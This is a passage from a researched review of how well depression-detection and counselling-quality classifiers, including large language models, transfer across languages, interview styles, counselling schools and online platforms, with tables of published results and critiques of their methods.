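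The direct evidence is limited but mostly unfavourable. Bucur and colleagues cite an evaluation in which large language models did better on original Arabic texts than on English translations. In another study, automatically translating lists of suicide-related words into languages with few digital resources produced spelling errors and missed cultural nuances. Models trained on many languages are an alternative to translation, but they often do worse than models built for a single language, as researchers found for Brazilian Portuguese and Hebrew.

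*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, includes one apparently encouraging result. One study it covers combined 162 Chinese interviews, translated into English, with two sets of American interviews and reached an accuracy of 0.90. This overall figure does not show how well the model did on the Chinese interviews. Some interviews may also have been in both the training and test data, because one American set is an extended version of the other and the study's total of 626 interviews counts both in full.

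### Signs that several languages share

The use of negative emotion words seems to carry over better than pronoun use as a sign of depression. *Social Networking Sites, Depression, and Anxiety* describes a study of Italian status updates in which people with higher depression scores used more words for sadness and other negative emotions.

Kruse, Rocca and colleagues (2025), in *This and that in depression*, looked for signs of depression shared across English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian, Filipino and Chinese. Participants chose "this" or "that", or the equivalent in their language, for each of 290 nouns. People tend to choose "this" for things that feel close to them. Those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 chose "this" more often for words connected with pain, sadness and fear.

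A model trained on all seven languages together had an F1 between 0.62 and 0.66 in six of them, where guessing would give about 0.5. In Chinese it was 0.40. Only 59 of the Chinese participants scored above the cut-off, too few to tell whether Chinese speakers really differ.

The task avoids many of the difficulties of ordinary speech because participants do not have to decide whether to disclose anything, and everyone responds to the same list of words. The results suggest that depressed people in several language groups feel closer to negative things, but people who feel the same may still talk about it differently. The signal was also weak. In the six languages other than English, word choices alone gave an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.59 for age and gender alone. Every language was in the training data, so the study did not test whether a model works in a language it was not trained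 on.

### Higher accuracy outside English

The meta-analysis by Fisher and colleagues seems to point the other way. It excluded studies based only on social media and pooled the accuracy of models that detect depression from interviews, messages and other text:

| Language | Studies | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 0.77 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Chinese | 9 | 0.81 | 0.70–0.88 |
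| Other languages | 8 | 0.82 | 0.76–0.86 |

Most of these studies trained and tested a model on the same dataset, so high accuracy in another language doesn't show that the signs of depression are the same as in English. A Thai study, for example, reports an accuracy of 0.90 for a model trained on Thai speakers and tested on other Thai speakers from the same sample. This is evidence that depressed people in that sample spoke differently from the others, but it doesn't show whether they spoke like depressed Americans.

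Suppose depressed speakers of one language say "I" more often, and depressed speakers of another talk more about tiredness. Two models, each trained on one of the languages, might have an accuracy of 0.80 in their own language and do no better than guessing in the other. A meta-analysis of only the same-language results would report 0.80 for both models and would not show that they fail in the other language.

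The differences in accuracy between languages may not be real either. Their confidence intervals overlap widely. In a meta-regression, which tests whether characteristics of the studies explain their results, the source of the text significantly predicted accuracy, but language did not. Pooled accuracy was 0.84 for structured clinical interviews and 0.70 for conversations with therapists. The Thai study used clinical interviews, while several of the English studies used text messages or online counselling. The Thai study also compared 40 patients with 40 healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart than the patients of a general practice.

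The share of depressed people also varied between studies, which makes plain accuracy misleading. In an English study of emails from cancer patients, 127 of 4,070 people were depressed, and a model with an accuracy of 0.925 found only 13% of the depressed people.

Even the English results come from a narrow range of data. More than half of the studies that Fisher and colleagues reviewed used one collection of American interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC). *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* lists ten models. Only four were tested on data other than their training data, and two of those four relied entirely on versions of the DAIC.

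To test whether signs of depression carry over, researchers would train a model in one language and apply it in another, using the same kind of interview and a questionnaire that measures depression the same way in both. They would also need a comparison model trained on local speakers. Without it, they couldn't tell whether the first model did poorly because the signs differ between languages or because the local text contains few signs of depression for any model to find, as may have been true of Black Americans' Facebook posts.

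## Does a model trained on one counselling style or one kind of text work on another?

In a recorded counselling conversation, the counsellor decides what to ask, when to press for detail and when to change the subject, based partly on what they already suspect. A classifier trained on the whole transcript can therefore learn how counsellors react to people who seem depressed instead of how depressed people talk. The specialist clinic's classifier relies partly on a short recorded conversation, so it could have learned the interviewer's reactions in this way, and in the general practice somebody else asks the questions.

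### What the interviewer's questions give away

The clearest evidence comes from DAIC-WOZ, the original interviews in an American collection that many depression studies use. The 189 participants talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. A person in another room controlled Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts such as "uh huh" and "could you tell me more about that?" *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that participants then filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9, and that a score of 10 or more counts as depressed.

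Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that models given both sides of these interviews scored highly because of Ellie's prompts. They used 107 interviews to train a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and ignores their order, and LongBERT, a version of BERT for long documents. They trained one version of each model on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's prompts, then tested both versions on 35 other interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. They also tried classifying a participant as depressed only if both versions did. F1 here is the average of the scores for the depressed group and the others, and the error counts are derived from those two scores.

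| Model | Text used | F1 | Errors in 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Participant's words | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | Combined rule | 0.90 | 3 |
| LongBERT | Participant's words | 0.72 | 9 |
| LongBERT | Ellie's prompts | 0.84 | 5 |
| LongBERT | Combined rule | 0.79 | 6 |

The score of 0.90 was the highest anyone had reported on this dataset from text alone, and the researchers got it by deliberately exploiting the bias. Ellie's side of an interview averages about 190 words, less than a third of the participant's, and none of those words describe how Ellie feels.

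The graph network assigns a probability of depression to every word, which let the researchers see where in each interview the evidence lay. The evidence in the participants' words was scattered over the whole conversation, while the evidence in Ellie's was concentrated in one stretch after the midpoint, where she asks about past mental-health problems. LongBERT scored 0.84 on the second half of Ellie's prompts, the same as on all of them, and 0.60 on the first half. In one interview, the graph network relied on just four questions and gave no weight to "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" Ellie may ask anyone that question, but a participant who says yes gets follow-up questions, which reveal the answer.

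This resembles the missing temperatures in intensive-care records, where the data reflect a doctor's decision. Here they reflect an operator's decisions, which help predict depression because people with past problems are more likely to be depressed now. But this signal depends on how one operator behaves.

Suppose the general practice gives its nurse a fixed list of questions to ask every patient. The interviewer's side of every transcript is then the same, so a model trained on prompts gives every patient the same score and has an AUC of 0.5. The combined rule flags a patient only when both the prompt model and the participant model do. If the list leaves out the follow-up questions, the prompt model will probably clear everyone, and the combined rule will then miss every depressed patient. If the list includes them, the prompt model may flag everyone, and the combined rule will then be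 no better than the participant model alone.

Deleting the interviewer's words removes the most obvious way for a model to use the questions, though perhaps not the only one. A person asked about therapy will talk about therapy, so the answers still partly reveal the questions.

### How far the finding holds

With only 35 interviews, the difference between 0.85 and 0.88 is one participant. Burdisso and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and do not mention using separate interviews to choose among them, so all the scores in the table are probably too high.

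*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, supports this. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar models and added the official DAIC-WOZ test set of 47 interviews, which they did not use to choose the settings. They also included E-DAIC, the extended American collection with a fully automatic interviewer, and ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls.

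| Interviews | Model | F1, participant's words | F1, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, same 35 interviews | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DAIC-WOZ, same 35 interviews | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
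| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The graph network's score fell by 0.26 on both kinds of text when it moved to the test set. Most of its apparent skill disappeared even though the interviewer, language and clinic had not changed. Labelling nobody as depressed would give an F1 of about 0.41. The advantage of the interviewer's prompts is also less secure than it looked in 2024, since Longformer did better on the participants' words in the DAIC-WOZ test set. It seems safe to say that the interviewer's words alone carry a good deal of information about the label, but not that they always carry more than the participant's.

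In the American interviews, the graph network trained on the interviewer's prompts again focused on a few questions, chiefly how the participant copes, whether they still go to therapy and whether it helps. This happened even with an automatic interviewer, because its questions also varied between participants.

The Italian result is harder to explain. Those interviewers were told to ask as little as possible, yet their words separated the two groups almost perfectly. Watawana and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the interviews, and found that the graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week. Transcription errors may also have contributed. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts, so the researchers treated all the sound between the participant's turns as the interviewer's and ran speech recognition on it. That sound would include pauses and background noise,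 and speech recognition can turn near-silence into words. In excerpts from E-DAIC, which the team transcribed in the same way, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!" If the depressed participants paused for longer, or sat in different rooms from the controls, the "interviewer's words" could reveal which group a participant was in. Either way, telling interviewers to ask little doesn't guarantee that they ask everyone the same questions.

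*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) leaves out ten DAIC-WOZ sessions with known problems, such as audio that does not match the transcript, missing interviewer prompts and a label that contradicts the questionnaire score. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns against splitting interviews into turns or short windows and then dividing these at random into training and test data, because the same person can appear in both and a model can score well by recognising the speaker.

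One study suggests that a model that detects depression from faces can keep some of its ability when the kind of conversation changes. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) applied models trained on E-DAIC interviews to people doing set tasks in a German clinical trial. The AUC ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 across set-ups, but the models often put everyone in the same class. The set-up with an AUC of 1.00 had an F1 of only 0.33 because it ranked the participants perfectly but its threshold classified them poorly. No test group had more than 13 people, so all these figures are very uncertain.

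### Classifiers that grade the counsellor

Some classifiers assess the counsellor rather than the client. Many deal with motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. The counsellor asks open questions and offers reflections, which either repeat the client's point (simple reflections) or add meaning to it (complex reflections). Confronting, warning and giving advice without permission count as mistakes.

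Researchers use coding schemes to measure how closely a counsellor follows motivational interviewing. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) has 28 codes for single utterances, 19 for the therapist and 9 for the client. The client codes distinguish "change talk", in which clients argue for changing, from "sustain talk", in which they argue for staying as they are. A related scheme, Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI), also uses summary figures such as the number of reflections per question, with 1 rated fair and 2 rated good. Coding by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers train classifiers to do it.

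Counselling models are trained on very different data. *Multi-label Multi-task Deep Learning for Behavioral Coding* (Gibson, Atkins and colleagues, 2018) used sessions from six clinical trials on addiction. *M³TCM* (Hossain, Alexandersson and Müller, 2024) used AnnoMI, a public set of demonstration videos from YouTube. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah, Holt and colleagues, 2022) labelled chats from 7 Cups, a website where volunteers support anonymous users. *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS* (Gunal, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes MIDAS, a dataset of Spanish videos. *KMI* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean dataset in which the language model GPT-4 wrote both sides of every dialogue.

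| Corpus | Who speaks | Who chose the labels | Agreement | Reflections per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials, 337 sessions | Counsellors with clients and, in two trials, also actors | Coders using MISC | Not reported | 1.15 |
| AnnoMI, 133 videos | People demonstrating the method | Expert annotators, with labels based on MISC | Not reported by Hossain and colleagues | 0.86 |
| 7 Cups, 734 chats | Volunteers with 30–60 minutes of training, and anonymous users | Three annotators, later with suggestions from a model | Krippendorff's alpha from 0.42 to 1, depending on the code | 0.38 |
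| MIDAS, 74 videos | Professionals and psychology students in demonstrations and role-plays | Three counsellors, for questions and reflections only | Intraclass correlation of 92% on five conversations | 0.47 |
| KMI, 1,000 dialogues | GPT-4 in both roles | A model, before GPT-4 wrote the sentence | Experts accepted 96% of 210 labels | 1.79 |

The agreement figures are not comparable because the Korean experts had an easier task. They saw a label and only had to say whether it fitted, and people accept many labels they would not have chosen themselves. On 7 Cups, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.95 for open questions but 0.59 for reflections and 0.42 for persuasion. Only 8 of the 17 codes reached 0.7, which Shah and colleagues had taken as a rough minimum.

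The last column, calculated from each corpus's label counts, shows how much the counselling differs. GPT-4's counsellor offers almost five times as many reflections per question as the 7 Cups volunteers. Some of this difference comes from how each team divided speech into units, but a classifier moved from one corpus to another would certainly have to label a different mix of behaviour.

A classifier used on a different kind of counselling would also lack labels for some of the behaviour there. Shah and colleagues dropped the codes for confronting, warning and raising concern because each occurred fewer than 50 times in 14,797 messages, so a classifier trained on their data could not label a message as confronting. They also had to add codes missing from the clinical schemes, including "chit-chat" and "inappropriate". Their example of an inappropriate message is "What are you wearing?" A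 classifier trained on the clinical trials would probably code it as an open question, which is good technique under the clinical scheme.

### Tests from one corpus to another

Hossain and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for therapists' utterances and 0.66 for clients'. They kept each video entirely in either the training or the test data, so they tested the classifier on new conversations, but all of these were demonstrations from AnnoMI. Shah and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.725, using only data from 7 Cups. Neither team tested its classifier on another corpus, and none of these five studies tested a classifier trained on demonstrations on real sessions. A clinic would most want to see that last test, because an actor playing a client in a teaching video has a reason to be clear, while a real client may ramble, go silent or change the subject.

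The 7 Cups study gives indirect evidence that the kind of text matters. Standard BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, had an average F1 of 0.600. A version pretrained on tweets reached 0.693, and further training on 120 million unlabelled 7 Cups messages raised this to 0.725. All three used the same labelled examples.

Gunal and colleagues ran the only direct transfer test, which was between languages. They paired MIDAS with a set of English videos collected the same way, so the type of conversation stayed roughly constant. They trained a multilingual version of BERT in one language, tested it in the other, and compared it with a single-language model trained in the test language. The models labelled each turn as a question, a reflection or neither.

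| Test language | Label | F1, trained in the same language | F1, trained in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Question | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | Reflection | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| English | Question | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| English | Reflection | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Performance fell most on reflections, probably because a question often has a recognisable form in either language, while identifying a reflection depends on what the client has just said. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because most turns are neither questions nor reflections. It was 0.89 in both transfer tests, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for the single-language models.

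The loss cannot be attributed to language alone, because the single-language models also differed from the multilingual model. Gunal and colleagues do not report how the multilingual model did when trained and tested in the same language. On the simpler task of telling questions from reflections, the model trained on Spanish did slightly better on English reflections than the English one (0.68 against 0.64).

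Counselling style may also differ between the two sets. The Spanish counsellors talked more than their clients and used more words about the future and restraint, such as "avoid" and "control". English-speaking counsellors used more perception words, as in "it sounds like". Gunal and colleagues link this to a more directive medical culture in many Spanish-speaking countries, though scripted teaching videos are weak evidence about a culture.

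The Korean dataset also relies on transfer, in this case from English to Korean. Kim and colleagues trained a model on AnnoMI to predict the counsellor's next move. They translated each unfinished Korean dialogue into English and used the model to pick the three most likely moves, then had GPT-4 write a Korean sentence to fit one of them. The Korean counsellor therefore follows the habits of counsellors in English-language videos. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the principles of motivational interviewing are the same everywhere. They may be right, but their dataset can't be used to test that claim because it was built on the assumption that the claim is true.

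### When one school's good practice is another's mistake

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches clients to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. The therapist sets an agenda, directs the work and assigns homework. In addition to their motivational-interviewing sessions, Gibson and colleagues had 92 CBT sessions rated on the Cognitive Therapy Rating System, which scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on 11 items, including the agenda and homework.

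One model was trained on both motivational-interviewing and CBT sessions, each with its own labels. When it applied the motivational-interviewing codes to the CBT sessions, it marked 16.6% of turns as inconsistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 7.4% in the sessions meant to follow that method. Some of the marked turns were poor by any standard, such as a therapist telling a client, "i need you to tell me what to do to help you." Many others were normal CBT, including a suggestion that the client find a way to "challenge the belief".

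A score based on these codes could rank an excellent CBT therapist below a mediocre motivational interviewer. The reverse would happen with the CBT scale, because a counsellor who sets no homework and no agenda would lose points for doing what motivational interviewing recommends. This is a clear example of concept shift, since the same sentence, such as "Write the thought down before Friday", is good technique in CBT but a mistake in motivational interviewing.

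The exact percentages are unreliable. Human coders marked only 2.3% of therapist turns in the motivational-interviewing sessions as inconsistent, about a third of the model's rate, and the model's F1 for this code was 0.235. If those figures describe similar turns, only about one in seven of the model's marks was correct even in motivational interviewing, the style it was trained on. Nobody coded the CBT turns by hand, so the true difference between the two schools is unknown, although its direction is what people familiar with them would expect.

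Training on both schools helped a little. Average F1 rose from 0.580 to 0.608 on the motivational-interviewing codes and from 0.758 to 0.773 on the CBT ratings. The gain almost disappeared when the models could use the neighbouring turns (0.615 against 0.619, and no difference for CBT). So pooling schools does no harm as long as each keeps its own labels, but it does not replace labelled sessions from the target school.

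Volunteers are also likely to do badly on a clinical scale. Kim and colleagues cite a study of online peer support in which 92.86% of the advice was given without permission and therefore counted against the adviser. Shah and colleagues applied their classifier to 63,012 rated chats from 7 Cups. Reflections, affirmations and persuasion with permission were associated with slightly better ratings, and each additional reflection raised the odds of a good rating by about 3.5%. Giving orders, which the scheme counts as a mistake, had no clear link with ratings. These are only correlations, and the ratings measure satisfaction rather than improvement, but they give some reason to check a quality score against what happens to clients before using it to judge counsellors.

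### From adults' questions to teenagers' forum posts

In *Signs of Struggle*, Kuber, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers for cognitive distortions, the patterns of thought that CBT tries to correct, such as concluding from one break-up that nobody will ever love you. They trained the classifiers on 2,526 English questions that people had sent to online therapists. They then tested them on held-out English questions, the same questions machine-translated into Dutch, and 450 posts from the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch helpline for people aged 8 to 18. The forum posts differ in style from the questions, with teenagers giving less background and reflecting less on their feelings.

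A multilingual language model had an F1 of 0.74 on the English questions and 0.73 on the Dutch translations. It scored 0.54 on the teenagers' posts, where random guessing scored 0.52. Kuber and colleagues conclude that register is a bigger obstacle than language.

The paper's other figures suggest that the model did somewhat better than the F1 of 0.54 implies. This F1 is an average over distorted and undistorted posts, weighted by the number of each. Together with the reported precision and recall, it implies that the model flagged more than three-quarters of the teenagers' posts. It caught roughly 95% of the distorted posts but cleared only about a third of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of around 0.64, which is poor but better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. These are estimates from averages over five test rounds. The model was trained on questions of which 63% contained a distortion,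 compared with only 39% of the forum posts, so a higher threshold for flagging posts might have recovered some of the lost performance.

The comparison between language and register is also confounded by other differences. Machine-translated questions from English-speaking adults are an easy test of Dutch, because only the words have changed. The forum posts also differ in the writers' age, the setting and who labelled them. The annotators, a computer science student and a mental-health researcher, were told to answer yes only in clear cases. On their first 100 posts they reached a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after they discussed their disagreements, and one of them then labelled the other 350 posts alone. If two people with the same instructions agree only moderately at first, a model trained on a different team's labels can hardly be expected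 to match theirs.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having a language model rewrite the English questions in the style of a Dutch teenager did not help (0.49). Adding labelled forum posts to the training data did help, but the result depended on the method. Plain retraining on the mixture gave an unstable 0.46, while the best method reached 0.73, as good as on the translated questions. This method slightly changes the numbers that represent each post so that a second classifier can no longer distinguish English adults from Dutch teenagers, which pushes the model towards features that indicate a distortion in both groups.

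### From one platform to another

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, reported a much larger drop in a much larger test. They trained four language models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, using 35,556 posts from a public collection on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The AUC is the average of four values, one for each category against the other three.

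| Test data | AUC | Average length in words | Share labelled depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, held-out posts | 0.983–0.987 | 118 | 57% |
| Reddit comments | 0.637–0.685 | 13.5 | 7% |
| Tweets | 0.596–0.611 | 19 | 30% |

These AUCs leave out a fourth model, which was trained on the Reddit comments before the study. On Twitter, all four models had accuracies between 0.41 and 0.47, and labelling every tweet "normal" would have given 0.44.

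The table does not isolate the effect of changing platforms, because several other things changed too. The Reddit comments and tweets came from emotion datasets and had no mental-health labels, so Pall and Yadav converted the emotion tags. Sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became "depression", fear became "anxiety", anger became "stress", and most of the rest became "normal". By this rule, a comment from someone disappointed by a film counts as depression, and a model that correctly recognised depressed people would be marked wrong for not labelling it that way.

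The texts were also six to nine times shorter. A 13-word comment lacks the room that a Kaggle post often has to describe symptoms and how they developed. The score of 0.98 may also be inflated, because the Kaggle collection merges posts from several sources. If the sources differ in their mix of categories, a model can score higher by recognising the source, as in the example of the two hospitals.

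Pall and Yadav argue that the labels can't explain the drop, because it hardly changed when they grouped the categories differently. Even with only two categories, normal and everything else, AUC fell by 27–35% on Reddit and 35–39% on Twitter. But every grouping is based on the same emotion tags, so comparing groupings doesn't test whether the tags measure mental health. Pall and Yadav acknowledge in their limitations that testing this would require new labels from human annotators.

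The fourth model gives better evidence of what caused the drop, because neither Reddit nor short comments were new to it. It had already been trained to recognise emotions on the same Reddit dataset used in the test. After training on the Kaggle posts, it still reached an AUC of only 0.703 on Reddit. The later training may have overwritten some of what it had learned, but the result suggests that much of the drop comes from the change of label and would have occurred on any platform.

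### Two repairs compared

The models were both inaccurate and overconfident on Twitter. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy rose from about 0.06 on Kaggle to between 0.50 and 0.54. BERT was right 46% of the time on Twitter, with an average confidence of about 97%.

Pall and Yadav compared two ways to use a small number of labelled posts from the new platform, 625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them into probabilities:

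p = softmax(z / T)

Here z stands for the raw scores of the four categories, which softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With two categories and a T of 8, roughly the value BERT needed on Twitter, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.64. Fine-tuning continues training the model itself on the same labelled posts.

| | No repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
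|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on Reddit, AUC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| BERT on Twitter, AUC | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BERT on Reddit, confidence gap | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| BERT on Twitter, confidence gap | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Across all models, temperature scaling reduced the confidence gap by 88% and left AUC almost unchanged, as expected, because dividing all the scores by the same number barely affects their order. Scaling makes a bad model's confidence better reflect how often it is wrong, which is useful if a person will review the uncertain cases, but it doesn't help the model find people it had missed.

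Fine-tuning raised AUC by 0.216 on average, or by 0.197 without one extreme result. The exact gain is uncertain because Pall and Yadav fine-tuned each model only once per platform. Still, a few hundred labelled examples recovered about half of the lost AUC, which also shows that short texts contain more usable information than the original models could extract. Fine-tuning left a somewhat larger confidence gap than temperature scaling did, but a developer could fine-tune a model and then scale it with further labelled posts.

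It is less clear what the models learned from those examples. The model with the highest AUC after fine-tuning on Reddit (0.925) had previously been trained on Reddit's emotion tags. A different model, also trained earlier on emotions, had the highest AUC on Twitter (0.961). The new labels were emotion tags too, so both models had a head start. A clinic that fine-tuned a depression classifier on such labels would get a better detector of sadness, but it would need diagnoses from its own patients to find out whether the classifier had also improved at detecting depression.

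## Do large language models remove the problem?

Fine-tuning recovered about half of the accuracy that Pall and Yadav's models had lost on Reddit and Twitter, but it took several hundred labelled posts, and a small practice may have no labelled patients at all. A large language model (LLM) seems to remove the need for labelled data. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of text and then tune it to follow instructions, so anyone can ask it in plain language to sort cases into categories. The general practice could paste in the transcript of a consultation and ask whether the patient would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

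### The case for yes

According to *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models like BERT could be adapted to a psychological task with limited data, while models like GPT-4 and Claude need very little. A model never fitted to the specialist clinic's records can't have learned that clinic's intake form or its interviewer's habits. Its training text also includes descriptions of feelings written by people from many countries, which no clinic could collect.

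Some results suggest that large language models (LLMs) may reduce the problem. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with conventional machine learning for emergency-department triage, the decision about who needs care first. The LLMs coped better with missing data and with shifts in the data's distribution. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a version of Llama-3 8B, a small open model, fine-tuned to recognise stigmatizing language in intensive-care notes. The model's accuracy was 97.2% on held-out notes and 97.9% at another health system.

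That second task resembles finding heart failure in doctors' notes, because the answer is already in the text. The researchers also annotated a dataset of more than 77,000 notes, so the result shows that an LLM can perform well outside the population it was trained on, but it provides little evidence about whether an LLM can work without training data.

### Where a training population still enters

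The population behind an LLM's pretraining text is roughly the people who write online. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* attributes the skew of this text partly to wealth, since people in richer countries are more likely to have internet access and to contribute content. The practice can ask the developer of a conventional classifier which patients it was trained on, but nobody could give a useful answer to that question for an LLM.

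The language of the prompt can change an LLM's assessment. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, LLMs rated depression as more severe, and recommended a therapist more often, when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in people. It isn't clear which rating is wrong, because the lower rating in Chinese may reflect a real difference in what the same complaint means, or it may reproduce a reluctance to call distress an illness. Either way, a bilingual patient could get a different result depending on which language the doctor typed in.

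Tuning adds the judgments of another group of people. Developers write rules about what the model should do, for example when a message is worrying enough to call for a helpline number, and pay raters to compare answers. Much of the non-English material for tuning is translated. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that guard models, which screen messages to and from a chatbot, now cover 17 languages in one case and 119 in another, but that their multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data. Like the translated depression posts described earlier, this data still reflects what English speakers say.

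*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested the safety behaviour of LLMs in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgments of identical prompts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. The test covers safety in general rather than mental health. The figure may also sound worse than it is. If it counts only prompts that received the same judgment in all 12 languages, and the languages deviate independently, each language would need to deviate on only about one prompt in six to produce it.

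Examples in the prompt act as a very small training set. They often help, and in the study of stigmatizing language only fine-tuning worked better. But if the practice borrows its examples from the specialist clinic, the model will treat severe, openly described depression as the standard case.

The threshold is easy to overlook, because a model that answers "yes" or "no" doesn't seem to have one. A researcher with access to the model's word probabilities can turn the answer into a score:

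p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its answer. If it always gives the likelier answer, it flags every patient for whom P(yes) is higher than P(no), a threshold that no doctor chose. Choosing a better threshold requires labelled data from patients, and the threshold will then suit patients like them. The model also has no information about whether 3% or 30% of the practice's patients are depressed. The practice could add this figure to the prompt, but the scores might not change by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

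### Depression in English, Spanish and Dutch speech

In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) used recordings from a study that followed people with major depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants talked about something they were looking forward to in the next week and filled in the PHQ-8. All three sites used the same task and questionnaire, which is rare in this field. The classifiers had to distinguish recordings with a score of 10 or more from the others.

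The seven models were old: BERT, RoBERTa, MentalBERT, FlanT5, GPT-2, an early LLaMA and a mental-health version of it. The researchers trained a small classifier on each model's numerical representations of the passages, rather than asking the models questions. They did this separately for each language and for all three together, using 208 recordings in each run. To see whether age and gender mattered, they repeated the experiment on samples balanced by age group, gender, or both.

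The language made a statistically significant difference for six of the seven models. Balancing age and gender together also did so for six, balancing age alone for one, and balancing gender alone for none. Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that age has a more pronounced effect than gender and that the models generally did best in English. Averaging their balanced accuracies over the seven models gives a less orderly picture:

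| Sample balanced by | English | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Severity and age | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Severity and gender | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Severity, age and gender | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Each language has the best result in at least one row. Each run used only about 31 recordings for testing, so classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes accuracy by about three percentage points, and averaging five runs removes only some of that noise. The study is decent evidence that results in one language don't reliably predict results in another, but weak evidence about which language has the advantage.

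The task may partly explain why all the averages are low. The recordings averaged roughly 30 words and were about something pleasant, whereas earlier research found signs of depression in people's stories about negative events but not positive ones. A current LLM would have only the same short recordings to classify.

### Synthetic patients in four languages

Real clinical conversations are scarce outside English, so researchers increasingly use LLMs to generate them. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested the simplest way of doing this. They took 12 personas that earlier researchers had validated in English, each describing a fictional patient with a set level of depression. They changed only the nationality and language, to produce Chinese patients who spoke Mandarin, Indian patients who spoke Hindi and Bangladeshi patients who spoke Bengali.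 GPT-4o-mini played the therapist in five short sessions with each patient.

Five LLMs, including GPT-4o-mini, then acted as judges. Each judge compared the sessions of two patients and chose the more depressed one or called a tie. Twelve patients make 66 pairs per language. Xu and Abdullah leave ties out of their accuracy figures, which inflates the accuracy of a judge that calls many ties. The table therefore shows how many pairs each judge ordered correctly, calculated from the reported percentages. Guessing would get 33 right.

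| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 57 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60 | 56 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 55 | 55 | 39 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53 | 50 | 34 | 25 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B's reported accuracy was 98% in English and 85% in Mandarin, but it ordered 55 pairs correctly in both languages. The percentages differ because reported accuracy excludes ties, and the model called ten ties in English and only one in Mandarin.

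The small models' mistakes in Bengali were also serious. In 17 of its 22 wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1-8B confused patients from different severity categories, such as moderate and severe.

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing nationality and language is not enough, because the dialogues lose some of their clinical signal. They acknowledge that the judges could be at fault instead. For Bengali, the results suggest that the judges are mainly at fault. Llama and DeepSeek-V3.2 read the same dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well as in English, so the signs of severity must have been there. In Mandarin, a language with far more training text, both stronger judges lost a few pairs, as one would expect if the dialogues themselves were less clear. But a difference of four to six pairs among 12 personas could be chance, and Xu and Abdullah ran no significance tests.

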